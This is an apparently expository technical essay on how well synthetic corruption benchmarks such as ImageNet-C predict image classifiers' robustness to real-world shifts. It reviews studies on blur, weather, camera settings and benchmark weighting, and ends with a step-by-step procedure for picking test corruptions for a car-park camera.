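*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 corruptions, stylised images and adversarial attacks. The natural ones used only unmodified pictures, such as ImageNetV2 (a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure), ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) and video frames.

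As with mCE, a gain on a shifted set may only reflect higher clean accuracy. To separate the two, they took 78 standard models, trained without any robustness method, and fitted a line that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Here β(*x*) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with clean accuracy *x*. If ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy usually reach 68% on the new set, a model with the same clean accuracy that reaches 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

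A method can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on shifted data. One of the video datasets scores a model on its worst prediction among neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but adversarial training made ResNet-50 networks 8.5 points less accurate on it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data when a method is applied to the same network.

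Many models were effectively robust on the corruptions, but this hardly predicted their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (correlation 0.24). For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05. Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural test sets, and it did not help reliably. A large network trained with Noisy Student on 300 million extra images cut the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on the same collection showed no gain.

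The 0.24 figure is weaker evidence against the corruption suites than it looks. Even the best of the accurate models rose only about two points above the line, which left little variation for any test to predict. ImageNetV2 images also aren't corrupted, so there is no particular reason for tolerance of noise or fog to help on them.

Results on brightness and Gaussian blur each correlated more closely with results on newly collected test sets than the average across corruptions did. But models trained on either corruption had no substantial effective robustness on those test sets, so a corruption can predict performance on real images without being useful for training.

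### Real blurry photographs

*The Many Faces of Robustness* provides the main counter-evidence, from photographs with the same kind of damage as the benchmark's images. Its researchers searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 pictures from 100 classes. The table compares errors (%) on these pictures with average errors on ImageNet-C's four blurs. The last column divides the gain over ResNet-50 on the real pictures by the gain on the synthetic ones.

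| Network | Synthetic blur | Real blur | Share of gain that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 | – |
| With adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 | – |
| With speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 | 60% |
| With AugMix | 54 | 54.4 | 39% |
| With DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 | 45% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 | 35% |
| Pretrained on ten times as many labelled images | 59 | 54.8 | 65% |
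| ResNet-152, a larger network | 58 | 54.3 | 63% |

The two tests rank the networks in nearly the same order. DeepAugment with AugMix has a slightly higher clean error than the ordinary ResNet-50 (24.2% against 23.9%), so its seven-point gain on real blur can't come from better clean accuracy. The gain is an example of effective robustness on natural photographs, which was rare in the larger study.

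The strongest augmentation methods kept only 35–45% of their gain on the synthetic corruptions, though, while a larger network and more pretraining data kept about 65%. The share for speckle noise is unreliable because it is based on a gain of only three points. The augmentation methods may have lost more because their training images resemble the benchmark's blurs, as Mintun and colleagues' work on training overlap would suggest. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the small differences between the middle rows could be due to chance.

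The same methods helped little with other changes. On shop fronts from Google Street View, a ResNet-50 trained on North American pictures had an error of 27.2% on new North American pictures and 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix lowered the error on the French pictures only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On clothing photographs with changed size, viewpoint, zoom or occlusion, no method improved results beyond what its gain on the ordinary test pictures would explain.

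These results are more consistent than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Gains on ImageNet-C partly carry over to photographs with similar damage, but carry over poorly or not at all when the objects, the places or the way the pictures are collected change.

### When clean accuracy predicts the result

Accuracy on some corruptions adds little to what clean accuracy already shows. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared accuracy on clean and shifted data for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They rescaled both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation between models that the line explains.

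| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10-C fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10-C brightness | 0.940 |
| Noise with the same covariance as the images | 0.93 |
| Ordinary Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Their explanation starts from a simplified problem with two classes, each a cloud of points with a normal distribution. Suppose a shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by α and the spread of each cloud by γ. Then, for linear classifiers on data with many dimensions,

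$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 90% clean accuracy gets about 82% on the shifted data, and one with 95% gets about 88%. Every model loses accuracy, but their ranking stays the same.

The formula fails when the shift changes the data's spread in some directions more than in others. Gaussian noise does this to photographs because their fine detail is weak, so the noise obscures it first. Two networks with equal clean accuracy may rely on fine detail to different degrees, so noise can reduce their accuracy by different amounts. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the noise the same covariance as CIFAR-10's images, which raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93.

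Fog therefore shows how far accuracy falls, but ordinarily trained networks rank in almost the same order on fog as on clean images. Robustness training can change this order. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained and adversarially trained networks do about equally well on fog, although the noise-trained one is over six points more accurate on clean images. For every corruption, accuracy follows clean accuracy more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and Miller and colleagues did not determine why.

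Clean accuracy isn't a dependable guide to natural shifts either. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from an unseen hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even make models with higher clean accuracy do worse under a shift.

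### Real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) studies semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues took models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and tested them on all 15 corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real street photographs from similar places in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives the correlation between the models' scores on each pair of tests.

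| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude that "we do not need to go into the wild" to collect shifted images. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark, repeats the comparison and reaches the same conclusion.

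A correlation of 0.759 accounts for only about 58% of the variation between models, and one of 0.349 for about 12%. Both correlations use raw scores, with no correction for clean accuracy. Better segmentation models usually do better on both kinds of test, which would produce a high correlation even if the corruptions measured nothing specific to weather.

A corruption's name is also an unreliable guide to which real conditions it predicts. Synthetic frost predicts results in real fog better than synthetic fog does. Brightness predicts results at night poorly, which isn't surprising because the corruption only adds light. Synthetic snow is more encouraging, since it predicts results in real snow well even though the two look different to a person.

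### Real cameras

Other researchers keep the scene the same and vary the camera settings. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of photographs of ImageNet pictures displayed on a screen. The test set uses 1,000 pictures from 200 classes. With the room light on and again with it off, the camera took five shots of each picture on automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings, for a total of 64,000 photographs.

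ImageNet-ES Diverse, from *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), has 192,000 photographs taken under a broader range of lighting than ImageNet-ES. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the main difference is that the newer set has photos of printed pictures, which reflect the room's light, while ImageNet-ES has photos of a screen, which emits its own light.

The 27 manual settings combine three values each of ISO (how strongly the camera amplifies its signal), shutter speed and aperture. Compared with the darkest setting, the brightest keeps the shutter open 250 times as long, admits about ten times as much light per unit of time and amplifies the signal 64 times as strongly, a combined factor of about 160,000. The photographs therefore include severe underexposure, which the corruption suites lack, and the camera's own noise and processing affect every picture.

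These sets test the camera more realistically than any corruption function, but because a screen or a print is flat, they can't reproduce fog that thickens with distance or blur that affects only the background.

### Where the corruptions depart from real photographs

#### One at a time

A photograph taken at dusk may be dark, noisy, blurred by movement and heavily compressed at once. The benchmark applies only one corruption to each image, so it can't show whether a model that tolerates blur and noise separately fails when they occur together.

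When corruptions do combine, their order matters. Blur arises before light reaches the sensor and noise arises on the sensor, so in a real photograph the noise lies on top of an already blurred picture. Suppose a program reverses the order, using ImageNet-C's settings at severity 3. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 and then averages each pixel over a defocus disc of 113 pixels. The averaging cuts the noise to

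$$\frac{0.18}{\sqrt{113}}\approx 0.017$$

which is almost invisible. The same two functions give a grainy blurred picture in one order and a nearly clean blurred one in the other. Becker and colleagues accordingly ask testers to record the order of any chain of corruptions.

#### Without regard to depth

In real fog, the light from an object fades with distance and the pale light of the fog itself takes its place. The usual formula is

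$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,\big(1-e^{-\beta d}\big)$$

where *J* is the colour in clear air, *d* the distance, *A* the colour of the fog and β its density. Fog that leaves an object 10 metres away with 80% of its contrast leaves one at 50 metres with 33% and one at 100 metres with 11%. ImageNet-C's fog at severity 1 leaves near and far objects alike with about 40%, and its random cloud pays no attention to what lies where. This is probably one reason why synthetic fog predicted so little about street scenes, which contain objects at very different distances.

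The benchmark's defocus and motion blur also apply the same blur to every pixel, whereas real blur often varies within an image. A lens focused on a distant building blurs the bicycle in front of it, and a passing car smears while the road stays sharp.

#### After the camera's processing

A camera's sensor records light in proportion to its strength. Software in the camera then reduces noise, adjusts colours, brightens dark tones and compresses the file. The benchmark adds its noise to the finished picture, so none of these steps acts on that noise.

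The brightening step alone changes the character of shot noise. On the sensor, its standard deviation is proportional to √*x*, where *x* is the amount of light. A typical brightening curve turns *x* into about *x*^(1/2.2), which multiplies small differences by an amount proportional to *x*^(1/2.2 − 1). The noise in the finished picture is therefore proportional to

$$x^{1/2}\cdot x^{1/2.2-1}\approx x^{-0.05}$$

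which is nearly constant. Real photon noise is about equally strong in dark and bright areas of a finished picture, provided that enough photons arrive. The benchmark starts from the finished values, so its shot noise is twice as strong where the value is 0.8 as where it is 0.2.

Noise reduction in the camera also averages neighbouring pixels, so the remaining noise forms soft blotches. These have less energy at the highest frequencies than the benchmark's pixel-by-pixel noise, so a model's score on the high-frequency corruptions may poorly predict its accuracy on a phone's night photographs.

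#### On centred objects

Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, often near the middle. Zoom blur leaves the middle fairly sharp, so it does less damage to these images than to a street scene with a cyclist at the edge. The mildest defocus blur in ImageNet-C spreads each point across a width of seven pixels. That has little effect on a dog 150 pixels wide, but it is about a third of the width of a 20-pixel traffic sign.

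Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) point out in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that ImageNet-C also has no occlusion, translation or rotation. The corruption functions change only the picture, whereas real snow changes the scene, covering roads and car roofs, and people wear different clothes in it.

### More realistic alternatives

#### 3D Common Corruptions

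ImageNet-3DCC uses the geometry of the scene to place its effects. The list in Wang and colleagues' survey has twelve corruptions:

- **Noise:** low-light noise and the noise from a high ISO setting.
- **Blur:** focus that is too near or too far, and camera movement either sideways or towards the scene.
- **Weather:** fog that thickens with distance.
- **Digital:** flash, reduced colour depth, bit errors and two kinds of video compression.

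This fixes the uniform fog and blur, but ImageNet pictures come without measured distances, so a program has to estimate them from a single photograph. A wrong estimate puts the fog or blur in the wrong place. The set also still applies one effect at a time to ImageNet's own pictures. Continuously Changing Corruptions, also in the survey, addresses the single-effect problem by applying the ordinary corruptions in random pairs whose severities change gradually.

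#### Generated images

The generated pictures of CNS-Bench, which Dünkel and colleagues used to show that rankings change with the strength of a shift, can change the scene itself, for example by covering an object in snow. The method trains a small add-on to an image generator for each combination of class and change. If θ stands for the generator's parameters, the altered generator is

$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{add-on}}$$

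and raising *s* strengthens the snow. The add-on stays switched off during the early steps of generation, which fix the layout, so the object keeps roughly the same shape and position.

A generator can also lose the object, and an answer scored as wrong would then be correct. Dünkel and colleagues therefore use CLIP and DINOv2 to compare each picture with a description of its class and with the unaltered picture. In a hand-labelled sample, this filter removed 88% of the pictures that no longer showed their class and 12% of the valid ones. An earlier filter that used only CLIP and text descriptions removed 90% of the pictures that no longer showed their class, but also 36% of the valid ones. Many of the valid pictures it removed were hard to classify, which made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was.

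The filter is a safeguard, but it also tends to remove pictures that CLIP and DINOv2 can't recognise, which could favour classifiers built on those models. Generated pictures also differ from photographs even before any change. A ResNet-50 classified 68% correctly when the generator worked from a plain text description, and 74% after the generator had learned what each ImageNet class looks like.

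#### Sorting by cause

Becker and colleagues classify existing corruptions by cause and by visible effect, so readers can see what a test leaves out. The four causes, in the order they affect an image, are the environment, the sensor and lens, the processing software, and later data transfer. The eleven visible effects include noise, blur, illumination and occlusion. Fog and a dirty lens can both make a picture hazy, but only the haze from fog depends on distance.

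One study tested object detectors on the 5,000 COCO validation images with 59 kinds of corruption: ImageNet-C's 19, another 24 from research on perceived image quality, and 16 that imitate failures of cameras and their electronics. The camera failures caused abrupt drops in performance and patterns that standard corruptions, including ImageNet-C's, don't represent well.

### Equal weights are a choice

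An average over corruptions is a weighted average whose weights are all the same. The general form is

$$A(f)=\sum_{c}w_c\,a_c(f),\qquad \sum_c w_c=1$$

where *a<sub>c</sub>*(*f*) is model *f*'s accuracy in condition *c* and *w<sub>c</sub>* the share of images in that condition. The shares can decide which model is better.

Take Yin and colleagues' ordinary and noise-trained networks, and a device whose pictures all have either fog or shot noise. The ordinary network's accuracy is 89.97% on fog and 67.73% on shot noise. The noise-trained network's is 71.94% and 92.33%. If a share *p* of the pictures is noisy, the two accuracies are

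$$A_{\text{ordinary}}=89.97-22.24\,p,\qquad A_{\text{noise}}=71.94+20.39\,p$$

They are equal when 18.03 = 42.63*p*, so *p* is about 0.42.

| Share of noisy pictures | Ordinary (%) | Noise-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0 | 71.9 |
| 20% | 85.5 | 76.0 |
| 42% | 80.6 | 80.5 |
| 50% | 78.9 | 82.1 |
| 80% | 72.2 | 88.3 |

With equal weights, the noise-trained network is more than three points ahead, but it would be more than nine points worse for a harbour camera with noise in one picture out of five.

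Clean images raise the threshold much further because the ordinary network is 2.57 points more accurate on them. If 90% of the images are clean and the rest have fog or noise, the noise-trained network is more accurate overall only when noise accounts for about 97% of the corrupted ones.

A third network, trained with AutoAugment, gets 94.63% on fog and 78.34% on shot noise, so it beats the ordinary network on any mixture of the two. The choice is then between it and the noise-trained network, which does better once more than about 62% of the pictures are noisy.

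#### Weights that predict natural shifts better

Three noises and four blurs make up 47% of the standard suite's average, although they test overlapping kinds of robustness. In the 2019 study, a network trained on any one of Gaussian, salt-and-pepper or speckle noise kept at least 96% of its clean accuracy on all three.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested whether a better selection predicts more. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups according to how far training on one helps with another. Five of the groups correspond roughly to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture. Then they drew thousands of random test suites from these groups. For each suite, they measured how closely the accuracy drops of 21 models matched the same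 models' drops on five natural test sets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of artistic renditions. These are the correlations averaged over the five sets:

| Corruptions in the suite | Groups represented | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.74 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.75 |

Six corruptions from six different groups predicted about as well as twelve from four. Variety was worth more than length.

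No single selection of corruptions was best for every natural shift. ImageNet-C predicted robustness less well than the 18-corruption suites on the renditions and on a set of unusually hard photographs, but better on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

These correlations are far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, probably because Laugros and colleagues use the plain drop in accuracy, without subtracting the drop that clean accuracy predicts. The higher figures are relevant to someone who only wants to guess which model will lose less accuracy, but 0.24 is the better guide to whether a training method adds robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

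### Choosing corruptions for a particular use

The procedure below is for someone who has a few candidate models and can collect pictures from the place where the chosen model will be used. The running example is a camera that recognises vehicles at a car park barrier.

1. List what can damage a picture at each of Becker and colleagues' four stages. For the barrier camera, that might be fog, rain and low sun in the environment, noise and a dirty lens at the camera, heavy compression in the software, and missing blocks in transmission.

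2. Draw about 500 pictures at random from different hours and seasons, and have two people mark the condition of each. If 5% are foggy, the standard error of that figure is about one point. Suppose the result is 80% clear, 12% dark and noisy, 5% foggy and 3% with dirt on the lens.

3. Pick one corruption for each condition and avoid near-duplicates. A condition with no counterpart in the standard suite, such as underexposure, needs a new function or one from another suite. If objects stand at very different distances, use the 3D version of fog and defocus. Test at least one combination that occurs often, such as darkness with noise, and apply the effects in the order in which they arise.

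4. Match the strength to the real pictures. The measurements in Becker and colleagues' tables need a clean copy of each image, which a photograph from the field doesn't have. A fixed camera offers a substitute, since it sees the same empty scene in clear weather and in fog. If the foggy scene keeps 70% of the variation in pixel values, even the mildest fog in ImageNet-C is too strong, and severities 1 to 3 of CIFAR-10-C are closer.

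5. Set the weights to the shares from step 2, including the clear pictures. If mistakes in one condition cost more, multiply its share by the cost and rescale the weights to sum to 1. Then work out how far the weights would have to move before another model came out ahead. If the answer is a point or two, the corruption scores can't settle the choice.

6. Run all the candidates on a large batch of unlabelled pictures from the camera. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compare ways of ranking models without labels and find that the best combine how confident the predictions are with how widely they spread over the classes. Their most reliable score is the nuclear norm of the table *P* of predicted probabilities, with *n* pictures and *k* classes:

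$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\cdot n}}$$

The norm in the numerator is the sum of the table's singular values. With ten classes and many pictures, the score is 1 if the model is certain every time and uses all classes equally, 0.32 if it is certain but always names the same class, and 0.1 if it spreads its probability evenly every time. The known weakness of such methods is severe class imbalance. Even a perfect model would score lower on pictures from a barrier camera that sees mostly cars, so this ranking is only a first check.

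7. Label a small real sample, with about 100 pictures from each condition so that the rare ones aren't lost, and use the shares from step 2 to combine the results. Compare two models on the same pictures and count only those that exactly one of them gets right. If model A alone is right on 22 foggy pictures and model B alone on 8, A leads by 14 points. The standard error of that lead is roughly √30/100, or 5.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

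8. Compare the real results with the synthetic ones, condition by condition. If computed fog and real fog put the models in a different order, replace or drop the computed version and use the labelled pictures for that condition. Agreement on noise is no evidence about fog, as the street-scene correlations show. Repeat the check on a fresh sample after a change of camera or camera software, since either can alter the noise and compression in every picture.
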